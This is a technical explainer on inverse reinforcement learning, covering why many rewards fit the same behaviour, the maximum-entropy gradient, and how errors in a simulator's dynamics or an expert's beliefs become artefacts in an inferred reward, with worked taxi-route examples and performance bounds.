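# Inferring Reward Functions from Real and Simulated Experience: Trade-offs and Validity

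## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where simulated data come in

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, higher for the ones the agent prefers. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with an engineer supplying the reward function and an algorithm searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observed agent, usually a person, is called the expert, and each recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions is called a demonstration.

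The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour predates the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists who estimated utility functions from choices in the 1970s. IRL is now used in autonomous driving and Google Maps, according to Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers have also applied it to helicopter flight.

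Demonstrations mostly come from the real world, but much of the remaining computation happens in a simulator. Testing a candidate reward means repeatedly finding out what behaviour it would produce, which would be risky with a real car, for example. Simulators are only approximate, and their errors can pass into the inferred reward, where they look just like the expert's preferences.

### A taxi driver's routes as a decision problem

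Researchers in this field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics (the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action but not on anything earlier.

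Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as such a process. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were some 900,000 moves through an intersection onto the next segment. The transition dynamics were trivial because each move always leads to the same segment.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. What it earns is the return, the sum of rewards along the way, with later ones counted less:

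r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. (The Pittsburgh model did without discounting: a trip ended at its destination and cost nothing from then on.)

The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and cut them into about 13,000 trips. They assumed that the drivers traded off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors consistently, and they wrote this trade-off as a negative reward, which was a weighted sum of 22 features of a route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining trips, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72% for a model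 that always picks the fastest route. These figures measure how well the reward predicts routes, but nobody could check the weights themselves, because no record exists of what the drivers cared about.

Inferring a reward is useful when copying an expert's actions is not enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where blindly following an expert's path would fail because the traffic is different each time. Writing the reward by hand is also hard, because a driver balances many factors, including following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. Cao and colleagues add a reason familiar to economists, which is that a pattern of behaviour holds only for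 the environment that produced it, so a forecast for a changed environment needs the underlying preferences. Using an inferred reward to train a policy under new dynamics is called reward transfer, and it places much stronger requirements on the reward than imitation does.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

The IRL problem is to find a reward under which demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, given the demonstrations and a decision process without its reward. When Ng and Russell set out the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they began by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is large. It contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because under that reward every route is as good as every other, including the one the driver took. It also contains every other constant reward.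 *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that rescaling a reward does not change the best behaviour, and that two rewards with quite different contents can both make the observed behaviour optimal.

A less obvious source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state and adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a route, the added terms cancel in pairs, because what the driver loses on entering a segment is regained, after discounting, on leaving it. The discounted total is Φ(s₀), the number at the starting state, so every route from the airport gains the same amount and the ranking of routes does not change. Yet the new reward may include a large bonus for leaving downtown and a large penalty for entering it, and anyone who read it at face value would conclude that the driver hates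 downtown. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter it.

The guarantee holds under any dynamics as long as the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. This condition matters when simulators are used, because many IRL methods learn a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the state and action. In such a reward, the shaping term becomes an average over possible next states, Φ(s) − γ E Φ(s′), which depends on the transition dynamics. The term is harmless under those dynamics, but in an environment where actions have other consequences, the same values are generally no longer potential shaping.

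Demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined in states the expert never visits. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many rewards consistent with the demonstrations imply different best policies, but that these differences arise in places the demonstrations never reached. For example, if a taxi driver has never driven a mountain road in snow, the driver's record doesn't show how they would weigh one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both ambiguities in one theorem. If the expert chooses with some randomness, and the starting distribution and dynamics are fixed, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping and up to arbitrary changes on states and actions that have probability zero under the expert's policy.

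Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm imitates an expert without having to identify the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that collects the same expected features as the expert's earns the same return whatever the true weights are. The ambiguity is a problem when the inferred reward will be transferred to a new setting. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that two rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, with any other task's reward added on top, only if they differ by a constant. Nearly all the rewards that fit one driver in one city would therefore lead to different driving in some other setting.

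### Experts who choose with some randomness

Real drivers do not take the single best route every time, and a model in which they do would have to rule out most of the data. The usual remedy is to assume a soft-optimal policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and continuing in the same manner, and V(s) for the value of being in s. Then

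π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

where the sums run over the available actions b and the expectation E runs over next states. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Cao and colleagues include a temperature λ that divides the Q values. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent comes ever closer to always choosing the best action.

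The same policy results if the agent maximises its return plus an entropy bonus, which rewards it for keeping its choices random. Economists also derive this policy from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the best option, but a random shock that the observer cannot see changes the value of each option every time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two models predict exactly the same data, so an observer need not decide whether the driver is erratic or has reasons that were not recorded.

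Assuming soft-optimality removes some of the ambiguity. A constant reward no longer explains all behaviour, because it predicts aimless wandering, which is not how taxis move. Rescaling the reward now has visible effects too, because at a fixed temperature a larger reward makes choices less random. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Adding Φ(s) − γ E Φ(s′) to the reward raises every Q(s, a) by exactly Φ(s), whatever the action. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q values at the same state, so they do not change. Kang also sets out the converse, a result that goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Under given dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by such a term.

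A count by Cao and colleagues makes this plausible. With n states and k actions in each, a reward table has nk entries. The choice probabilities at each state sum to one, so a perfectly known policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state. On a network like Pittsburgh's, a table with an entry for each of the 900,000 moves would keep some 300,000 degrees of freedom even if the drivers' habits were known perfectly. The researchers made the problem manageable by restricting the reward to 22 features, a choice the data did not force. Economists often instead fix the reward of one action in each state by assumption, as Kang describes. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. The rest of the reward then follows from the policy, the discount factor and the transition dynamics, provided all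 three are right.

### The maximum-entropy objective and its gradient

Maximum-entropy IRL turns these assumptions into a procedure. Gleave and Toyer present it in two forms, which give the same solution when the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). The first finds the most random policy among those that collect the same expected features as the expert, which avoids assumptions the data don't require. The second finds the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable, assuming the expert is soft-optimal. The weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature-matching constraint in the first form.

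The gradient, meaning the direction in which to change θ, comes out of the likelihood form in a few steps. The log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Replace Q by its definition and this becomes r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s). Now add up these terms along a demonstration, each with its discount. The value of every state after the first occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains, apart from terms that do not involve θ, is the expert's average return under the candidate reward minus the value of the starting state:

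L(θ) = E_expert (Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)) − V(s₀)

Differentiating V(s₀) and unrolling the recursion gives the average discounted features of the policy that is soft-optimal for the current θ. Hence

∇L(θ) = E_expert (Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)) − E_π (Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ))

The gradient is the expert's average features minus the average features of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Suppose the drivers' trips average six miles of interstate and two left turns, while the policy for the current weights averages four miles and three left turns. The update raises the weight on interstate miles and lowers the weight on left turns. The algorithm then computes a new policy and repeats the comparison until the averages agree.

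The values in the derivation cancel only if the average next-state value that the learner computes from its transition dynamics equals the average over the next states in the recordings. Gleave and Toyer justify this by assuming that the expert acted in the same decision process in which the learner plans, and they note that even then the two averages are only approximately equal for a finite set of demonstrations. If the learner plans in a simulator, this assumption means that the simulator must match the decision process in which the expert acted.

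The occupancy measure offers a compact way to say the same thing. For a policy π it is

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

or how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is the sum over all states and actions of (ρ_expert − ρ_π) φ. If the reward is a plain table, the update raises each entry where the expert goes more often than the current policy does, and lowers it where the expert goes less often. Both occupancy measures depend on the transition dynamics, but in different ways. The world itself has already applied its dynamics to the expert's, and the learner merely counts. For its own policy the learner has to get the dynamics from somewhere.

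Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm uses a map of Pittsburgh's roads to calculate the expected visits to each road segment. It works backwards from the possible end states to obtain action probabilities, then carries the starting distribution forwards through the network, step by step, to obtain the expected visits. Both passes use the transition probabilities at every step. In larger or continuous problems these sums are infeasible, so the learner estimates its policy's average behaviour from rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions produced by running that policy. Guided cost learning, a method for robots with unknown dynamics, uses such samples.

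Random transitions require some care even when the dynamics are exactly right. The 2008 algorithm was designed for deterministic transitions and handles random ones with an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that the approximate model can give a very high probability to a lucky path with a large return, as though the agent had chosen the random outcomes, and so it implies risk-seeking. The later version of the method, maximum causal entropy IRL, which the formulas above follow, lets each choice depend only on what the agent knows at the time.

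### Three uses of simulation

"Simulated data" can mean any of three things here, and they play very different parts in the gradient.

An engineer can build a simulator by hand, from physics or a road map, and run the learner's policy in it. The rollouts supply the second average. Without such a simulator, researchers can fit a dynamics model (also called a world model) to recorded transitions and generate the rollouts in it. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for learners with no access to the real system. It fits the model to expert demonstrations and a larger set of lower-quality recordings, then alternates between improving the policy inside the model and adjusting the reward, with a penalty on what the policy does in model rollouts. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) adopts a policy-learning method that starts its model rollouts from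 recorded states and stops them after a set number of steps, so the model's errors have less time to accumulate.

People can also give demonstrations inside a simulator. When researchers record someone driving a simulated car, for example, the recording belongs in the first average, with the expert's demonstrations.

Only human demonstrations add information about what the expert wants. A simulated rollout depends on the current guess at the reward, the simulator's dynamics and random numbers, and any information these contain about the expert's preferences came from the demonstrations. Running a million more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of what the current policy would do in this simulator, but it does not improve the estimate of the expert's average features or correct errors in the simulator. The extra precision may even make those errors harder to suspect. Rollouts are still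 necessary because they provide the policy's average features, which are compared with the expert's.

### Why researchers mix real and simulated data

In principle, a learner could obtain both averages by trying out each intermediate policy in the real world. The first obstacle is the amount of interaction this requires. Ren and colleagues describe a task shaped like a branching tree, with reward at a single end point. The learner may have to search the whole tree to find it, and after the next update the reward may be on another branch, so the search begins again. A tree with twenty successive two-way choices has more than a million end points. Ren and colleagues observe that such interaction is slow and unsafe in the real world, and takes a lot of computing time even in simulation.

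Gathering real data can also be dangerous, because the reward is wrong early in the procedure and the policy that is optimal for a wrong reward may do anything. Jarboui and Perchet name self-driving cars and medicine as fields where gathering data with poor intermediate policies is costly or unethical. In medicine, a program could treat patients badly while learning what doctors value.

A team might then use the demonstrations to estimate the dynamics as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) notes that demonstrations show desired behaviour in desired states, and are often a poor basis for estimating what would have happened otherwise. In theory, a soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, so a long enough record would cover everything the expert could reach, but some actions are extremely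 rare. If steering off the road is worth 14 units less than staying on it, the model gives it a probability of less than one in a million at each opportunity. Without an example in the record, the learner has no evidence that leaving the road ends badly, so it cannot work out what a policy that risks it would earn. Yue and colleagues describe a related failure in the reward itself, which they call reward extrapolation error. Outside the states that the data cover, a flexible reward function can take values that misdirect any policy trained on it.

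Herman and colleagues estimate reward and dynamics together from demonstrations alone, with some success. The expert's choices reflect beliefs about their consequences, so the frequency of each choice gives some information about transitions that never occurred. This is an ingenious use of the data, but both the reward and the dynamics have to be estimated from the same choices.

Simulated data alone do worse. Rollouts without demonstrations provide no evidence about a demonstrator's reward. Demonstrations given entirely in a simulator do, but people's behaviour there also depends on the simulator's steering and field of view, and perhaps on the absence of danger. People new to the simulator may also act as though real physics applied. Herman and colleagues separate the agent's belief about the dynamics from the true dynamics for a similar reason. A person with a mistaken belief follows a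 mistaken policy, and an observer who overlooks the mistake will attribute the resulting behaviour to the person's preferences. They also note that many applications have no realistic simulator, and that they knew of no earlier study of how robust IRL is to a wrong transition model.

The common compromise is to estimate the expert's average from real demonstrations and the learner's from simulated rollouts. Any available real transitions, including clumsy ones by non-experts, help make the simulator more accurate.

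### What it means for a simulator to be faithful

Fidelity usually refers to the dynamics, meaning whether the same action in the same state has the same consequences, with the same probabilities, as in reality. A dynamics mismatch is a difference between the dynamics under which the expert acted and those the learner uses. Ren and colleagues mention cars with different wheel friction, whose drivers may want the same things even though the cars respond differently to the brake. Some methods skip the reward and learn the Q function directly. Ren and colleagues doubt that these methods give consistent results on recordings from such a mixed fleet, because Q values depend on the dynamics.

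A simulator can also be wrong about sensing. The learner usually has the exact state inside the simulator, but records of the expert's behaviour can be sparse and noisy. Ziebart and colleagues had sparse GPS points, which they fitted to the road network with a statistical filter, and they discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. The expert may also see things that the state leaves out. The 22 features in the Pittsburgh study describe the roads and turns but not the congestion on a given afternoon. Even if the model were accurate about where each turn leads, a driver who avoided a wide, fast road because it was jammed would be indistinguishable from one with some dislike of wide, fast roads.

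Finally, the next state on a highway depends on the surrounding drivers, who react to the learner's car. A simulator that replays recorded traffic may get every vehicle's position right and still fail when the learner's car changes lanes, because the replayed car behind will not brake. Rollouts then contain collisions that a real driver would have prevented, which shifts the learner's average features. The other drivers are formally part of the transition dynamics, so this is also a dynamics mismatch, but modelling the tyres more accurately will not fix it.

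## How an error in the simulator becomes an error in the reward

An expert may choose an action for its own sake or for its likely consequences, but a demonstration records only the choice. An IRL algorithm uses the transition dynamics to estimate those consequences and attributes whatever they don't explain about the choice to the reward. If the dynamics come from an inaccurate simulator, the algorithm attributes too much or too little of the choice to its consequences, and compensates with an error in the reward it infers.

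### A formula for the error

For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and P stands for the real transition probabilities. The term log π(a | s) reflects how often the expert takes the action. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect comparisons between them. The sum is the value of where the action leads. If an expert often takes an action that leads somewhere poor, the action must have a high reward of its own.

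Cao and colleagues prove that this formula gives exactly one reward for every choice of V, as long as the policy gives each action some probability. Suppose for now that a learner knows both π and V exactly, and has only the dynamics wrong. It puts the simulator's probabilities P̂ into the formula in place of P. Subtracting the true reward from the inferred reward r̂ leaves

r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)

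This difference is the simulator artefact. If the simulator overestimates how well an action turns out, the inferred reward contains a penalty for that action, and if it underestimates this, the inferred reward contains a bonus. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so adding a constant to V doesn't change the artefact, which depends only on differences in value between the possible next states. A simulator that confuses two equally good parking spaces therefore adds no error to the reward. For a given error in probability, the artefact is proportional to the difference in value. More demonstrations do not shrink the artefact unless someone uses them to correct P̂, because the formula already assumes perfect knowledge of the expert's policy.

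A similar term appears when the expert always takes the best action. The data then supply mostly inequalities, because the expert's actions only have to be at least as good as the alternatives. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the whole set of rewards that satisfy these inequalities, and *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier result about such sets to several agents. For every reward that explains the behaviour under the real dynamics, there is one that explains it under the estimated dynamics and differs from the first by at most γ Σ |V(s′)(P − P̂)(s′ | s, a)|, plus a term for actions that the expert never takes but the learner's estimated policy includes. The result guarantees that a nearby reward exists, but an algorithm may still choose a different one from the set.

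### Two roads to the same goal

Suppose a driver is at a fork. The short road leads to a goal worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a ditch worth 0. The long road always leads to the goal but carries a penalty of 1. The trip ends at the goal or in the ditch, and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner knows the values of the goal and the ditch. In the simulator, the short road leads to the goal with probability 0.95.

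For the driver, the short road is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 and the long road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A soft-optimal driver therefore takes the long road with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69% of the time.

The learner fits a reward to these choices using the simulator's probabilities. In the simulator, the consequences of taking the short road are worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, so a driver with no feelings about the road itself would take it 63% of the time. The real driver takes it only 31% of the time. To account for this, the inferred reward includes a penalty for taking the short road of 1.35, which matches the formula's result of 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.95) × 10 = −1.35. The inferred penalty for the long road is correct because the simulator's probabilities for that road are correct. Anyone reading the inferred reward would conclude that the driver dislikes the short road itself, perhaps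 because of its surface or the scenery.

Inside the simulator, this reward reproduces the driver's choices exactly. The penalty lowers the value of the short road from 8.55 back to 7.2, and the simulated driver takes the long road 69% of the time. Comparing choices alone would not reveal a problem, but the outcomes differ. About 6.2% of real trips end in the ditch, compared with 1.6% of simulated ones.

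Now suppose the council repairs the short road so that it always reaches the goal, and the driver knows this.

| Road conditions | Reward | Value of short road | Value of long road | Share taking short road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, before repair | True | 7.2 | 8 | 31% |
| Simulated, before repair | Inferred | 7.2 | 8 | 31% |
| Repaired | True | 9 | 8 | 73% |
| Repaired | Inferred | 7.65 | 8 | 41% |

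The short road is now better under the true reward, but the long road is still better under the inferred reward. The inferred reward includes a penalty that offset the simulator's overly optimistic predictions about the short road. Since the repair, those predictions are no longer too optimistic, but the penalty remains. A planner who relied on the inferred reward would underestimate traffic on the repaired road by more than 40%.

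Even with a perfect simulator, a learned reward can fail to transfer, because several rewards can explain the same demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of models of the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) traces the ambiguity to the environment's dynamics, which determine which components of the reward the demonstrations can reveal. In the fork example, a learner could have a perfect simulator but wrongly assume that the goal and the ditch were equally valuable. It would still reproduce the driver's choices, but it would attribute them entirely to a dislike of the short road and predict that 31% of trips use that road after the repair. The example gives the learner both end values to avoid this problem, so the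 error in the table comes only from the simulator.

### When the learner does not know V

In most applications nobody tells the learner what the later states are worth. Write W for the learner's V minus the true one. The total error is then

r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ Σ (P − P̂)(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + W(s) − γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

The terms with W are potential shaping under the simulator's dynamics, so they leave the optimal policies unchanged there, but generally not in the real world. A learner's W could happen to cancel the artefact, but this is unlikely in a large problem because W has one number per state and the artefact has one per state and action.

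Setting V to zero everywhere keeps the simulator out of the formula, because the reward is then log π(a | s), which contains no transition probabilities. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this "pseudo-reward" gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the dynamics in which the expert acted. At the fork, the logarithms of 0.31 and 0.69 differ by 0.8, which is the difference between 7.2 and 8.

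However, the pseudo-reward can't predict how repairing the short road would change the driver's choices. It combines the driver's old habits with where the roads lead, so it predicts that 31% of trips will use the short road, however good that road becomes. To recover a more meaningful reward, van der Laan and colleagues generalise the economists' normalisation by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy, instead of the reward for one action. They then use the transition probabilities to solve for the rest of the reward, so errors in those probabilities lead to errors in the reward. The result can be the expert's actual reward only if that reward also satisfies the normalisation.

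### Rewards that depend only on the state

Some researchers use rewards that depend only on states, not actions, when they expect a dynamics mismatch. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, argue that the actions needed to reach a goal depend on the dynamics, so a learner in a different environment should not be given a preference for particular actions. With a state-only reward, the artefact cannot be a penalty on the short road, so it has to appear elsewhere.

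Suppose the long road's penalty of 1 is known, and the learner adjusts only the values of the goal and the ditch. The driver accepts the penalty to reduce the chance of ending in the ditch. In reality, the long road reduces that chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, or 0.8 more than the penalty. In the simulator, the reduction is only 5 points, so the goal has to be worth 40 more than the ditch for the reduction to be worth 1.8. If the goal stays at 10, the ditch drops to −30, and the driver appears to have an extreme aversion to the ditch.

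The inferred reward predicts the driver's behavior correctly if the road is fully repaired, because nobody ends in the ditch and the ditch's value doesn't matter. But suppose the repair only raises the short road's success rate to 0.9. The driver would then take it 52% of the time under the true reward, but the inferred reward predicts 7%.

With more actions, there may be no suitable state values at all. Add a third road that has no toll and reaches the goal with probability 0.9, both in reality and in the simulator. The driver's choices between this road and the long one imply that the goal is worth 10 more than the ditch, but the choices between the short road and the long one still imply 40. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for a purely state-only reward to exist. One set of state values has to satisfy

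log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = γ Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a₀)) V(s′)

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed reference action. With k actions there are k − 1 such equations per state and only one unknown per state, so most policies fail the condition. A failure could mean that the simulator is wrong, or that the expert really does care about actions. For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. At the fork, a compromise would land between 10 and 40 and explain neither comparison.

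So far the learner has fitted the driver's choices. Many algorithms instead match how often the expert visits each state, as in the feature-matching form of maximum-entropy IRL. The two approaches agree when the dynamics are right, but they can give opposite answers when the simulator is wrong. The real driver ends up in the ditch on 6.2% of trips. In the simulator, even a driver who always takes the short road ends up there on only 5%, so no policy can match the observed rate. The gradient update therefore keeps raising the ditch's reward without converging, whereas fitting the same driver's choices in the same simulator gave the ditch a very low reward.

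Even when a learner can match the expert's visits, doing so can misrepresent the expert. In a small example by Viano and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad state. The good action always works for the learner, but for the expert it sometimes fails and leads to the bad state. If it fails 20% of the time, a learner who matches the expert's visits has to deliberately choose the bad state 20% of the time, even though the expert only ended up there by accident. Viano and colleagues also bound the return that a learner can lose through such a mismatch between its dynamics and the expert's.

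They give a test for whether a matching policy exists. Let ρ(s) be the expert's occupancy measure for state s and P₀ the starting distribution. A policy π that produces the same visits in the simulator must satisfy

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) P₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) π(a′ | s′) P̂(s | s′, a′)

for every state s, where the sum runs over all preceding states s′ and actions a′. This equation balances the visits to a state against the ways of getting there. The unknowns are the action probabilities π, which must also sum to one in each state. Together these requirements form a system of linear equations. It has a solution exactly when adding the column of constants to the matrix of coefficients does not increase the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent columns.

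Viano and colleagues state this rank condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is only necessary, because their system of equations leaves out the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative. The two-road example passes the rank test because taking the short road with probability 1.24 and the long road with probability −0.24 solves the equations. A practical check therefore has to include the inequalities too, which a standard linear programming solver can do.

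Matching visits to each state-action pair is harder still. The frequencies of these pairs determine the policy, so the learner would have to copy the expert's policy exactly. But Viano and colleagues point out that the same policy leads to different states under different dynamics. The learner can therefore match the expert's frequencies only if the mismatch in dynamics doesn't affect the visits, for example because it concerns actions the expert never takes.

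### The dynamics the expert believed in

The derivation so far has assumed that the expert knows the real transition probabilities. People choose according to what they expect to happen, which may be something else. If P_B stands for the probabilities the expert believed in, and V_B for the value of each state calculated from those beliefs, the artefact becomes

r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ Σ (P_B(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V_B(s′)

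The real dynamics no longer appear in the formula, so even a physically perfect simulator can produce an artefact in the inferred reward if the expert misjudged the physics.

Suppose the simulator now has the correct probability of 0.8 for the short road, but the driver mistakenly believes it is 0.95. The driver values the short road at 8.55 and takes it 63% of the time. In the simulator, the road's consequences are worth only 7.2, so the learner adds a bonus of 1.35 for taking it, and the driver appears to enjoy danger. Once the road is repaired and the driver knows it, the driver would take it on 73% of trips under the true reward, but the inferred reward predicts 91%. The learner would have inferred the correct reward if the simulator had also used 0.95.

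An inaccurate simulator helps with inferring the reward only if its errors match the expert's. The learner needs the dynamics the expert believes in to interpret the demonstrations, and the real dynamics to plan a policy that will work. Herman and colleagues' formulation allows the two to differ, but their experiments on joint estimation assume that the expert's beliefs are correct.

A researcher needs information beyond a driver's choices to separate the driver's beliefs from their rewards. A driver who takes the short road 31% of the time may believe that taking it succeeds with probability 0.8 and neither like nor dislike the road itself. The same driver could also believe that the probability is 0.95 but dislike the road, with a reward penalty of 1.35.

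In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks whose rewards are already known. They look for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal, then use these dynamics to infer rewards in new tasks. One known task is usually too few, because a model in which every action leads straight to the target would explain anything the person did. Several tasks with different targets rule out this model. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout.

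Reddy and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users in a grid world, where they knew both the rewards and the users' mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards when it used the real dynamics, but recovered them accurately when it used the estimated beliefs instead.

In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The dynamics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. An assistance program then used these dynamics to estimate where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would take the spacecraft there in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

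This is good evidence that the fitted dynamics describe the players' actions better than the real ones do, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might also look like a person playing a slower game, and the assistance could help them too. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may instead know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. For reward inference, planning with simplified dynamics has the same effect as a mistaken belief, since the relevant dynamics are the ones the person used when choosing.

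Experts' beliefs are probably more accurate when they often see the results of their choices. A taxi driver who ended up in a ditch on one short trip in five would soon learn the odds. But a driver who has never had an accident on an icy bridge may badly misjudge the risk, and reward inference with an accurate simulator would then treat that mistake as a preference.

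## What theorems say about the size of the error

At the fork, the learner knew everything except one probability, so the error in the reward could be worked out exactly. A general theorem has to cover learners who know much less. Several such theorems about slightly wrong dynamics reach different results, which can all be true because they measure different things under different assumptions. One limits the harm, another rules out any useful limit, and a third gives an error in the reward that shrinks along with the error in the dynamics.

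### A bound on lost performance

Viano and colleagues compare two learners that will act in the same environment, with transition probabilities P_L. Both use maximum causal entropy IRL. One learns from an expert who acted in that environment, and the other from an expert with the same reward who acted under different probabilities P_E. The mismatch is

d = max Σ |P_L(s′ | s, a) − P_E(s′ | s, a)|

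where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over all states and actions. This quantity, the largest L1 distance, lies between 0 and 2. At the fork, where the simulator has 0.95 instead of 0.8, it is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and never exceeds |R|max in size. The two learners' true returns in their shared environment then differ by at most

γ |R|max d / (1 − γ)²

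With |R|max = 1 and d = 0.1, an action leads to the wrong place at most 5% of the time. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 9. Returns then lie between −10 and 10, so the largest possible gap is 20, and the bound rules out more than half of that range. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 990 but the largest possible gap is 200, so the bound gives no information. The bound is informative only if d is below 2(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.22 for γ = 0.9 and 0.02 for γ = 0.99.

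When the reward depends only on the state, a learner that visits every state as often as its expert did earns the same return as that expert. The difference between the learners' returns is therefore the difference between the best returns available under P_L and P_E, which an existing result on similar decision processes bounds. The theorem applies only where the learner can match the expert's visits exactly, which was impossible in the two-road simulator. Even where it applies, the inferred reward that produced the match may be very different from the expert's, because the proof does not use the inferred reward.

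The theorem covers performance in the environment where the learner trains, but a team that trains in a simulator cares about performance in the real world. Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to judge how accurate a learned simulator must be. The same bound also applies to real-world performance, though the argument is slightly different. If the policy's visits in the simulator match the expert's visits in reality, the policy's return in the simulator equals the expert's return in reality. By the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how much one policy's return can differ between two sets of dynamics, moving the policy to the real world then changes its return by no more than the bound.

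Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, citing the small example in which the expert's good action sometimes fails and leads to a bad state. The gap in that example is proportional to d, as in the bound, but smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the good action can fail only once, at the start. For γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.9 and the bound is 9. For γ = 0.99, the gap is 9.9 and the bound is 990.

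A harsher version comes much closer. The agent earns 1 for every step in the good state and −1 for every step in the bad state, which it can never leave. The learner can always stay in the good state, but the expert fails to stay there 5% of the time at every step. To match the expert's visits, the learner must deliberately enter the bad state at the same rate. Its return then falls short of the best possible by 6.2 for γ = 0.9 and by 166 for γ = 0.99.

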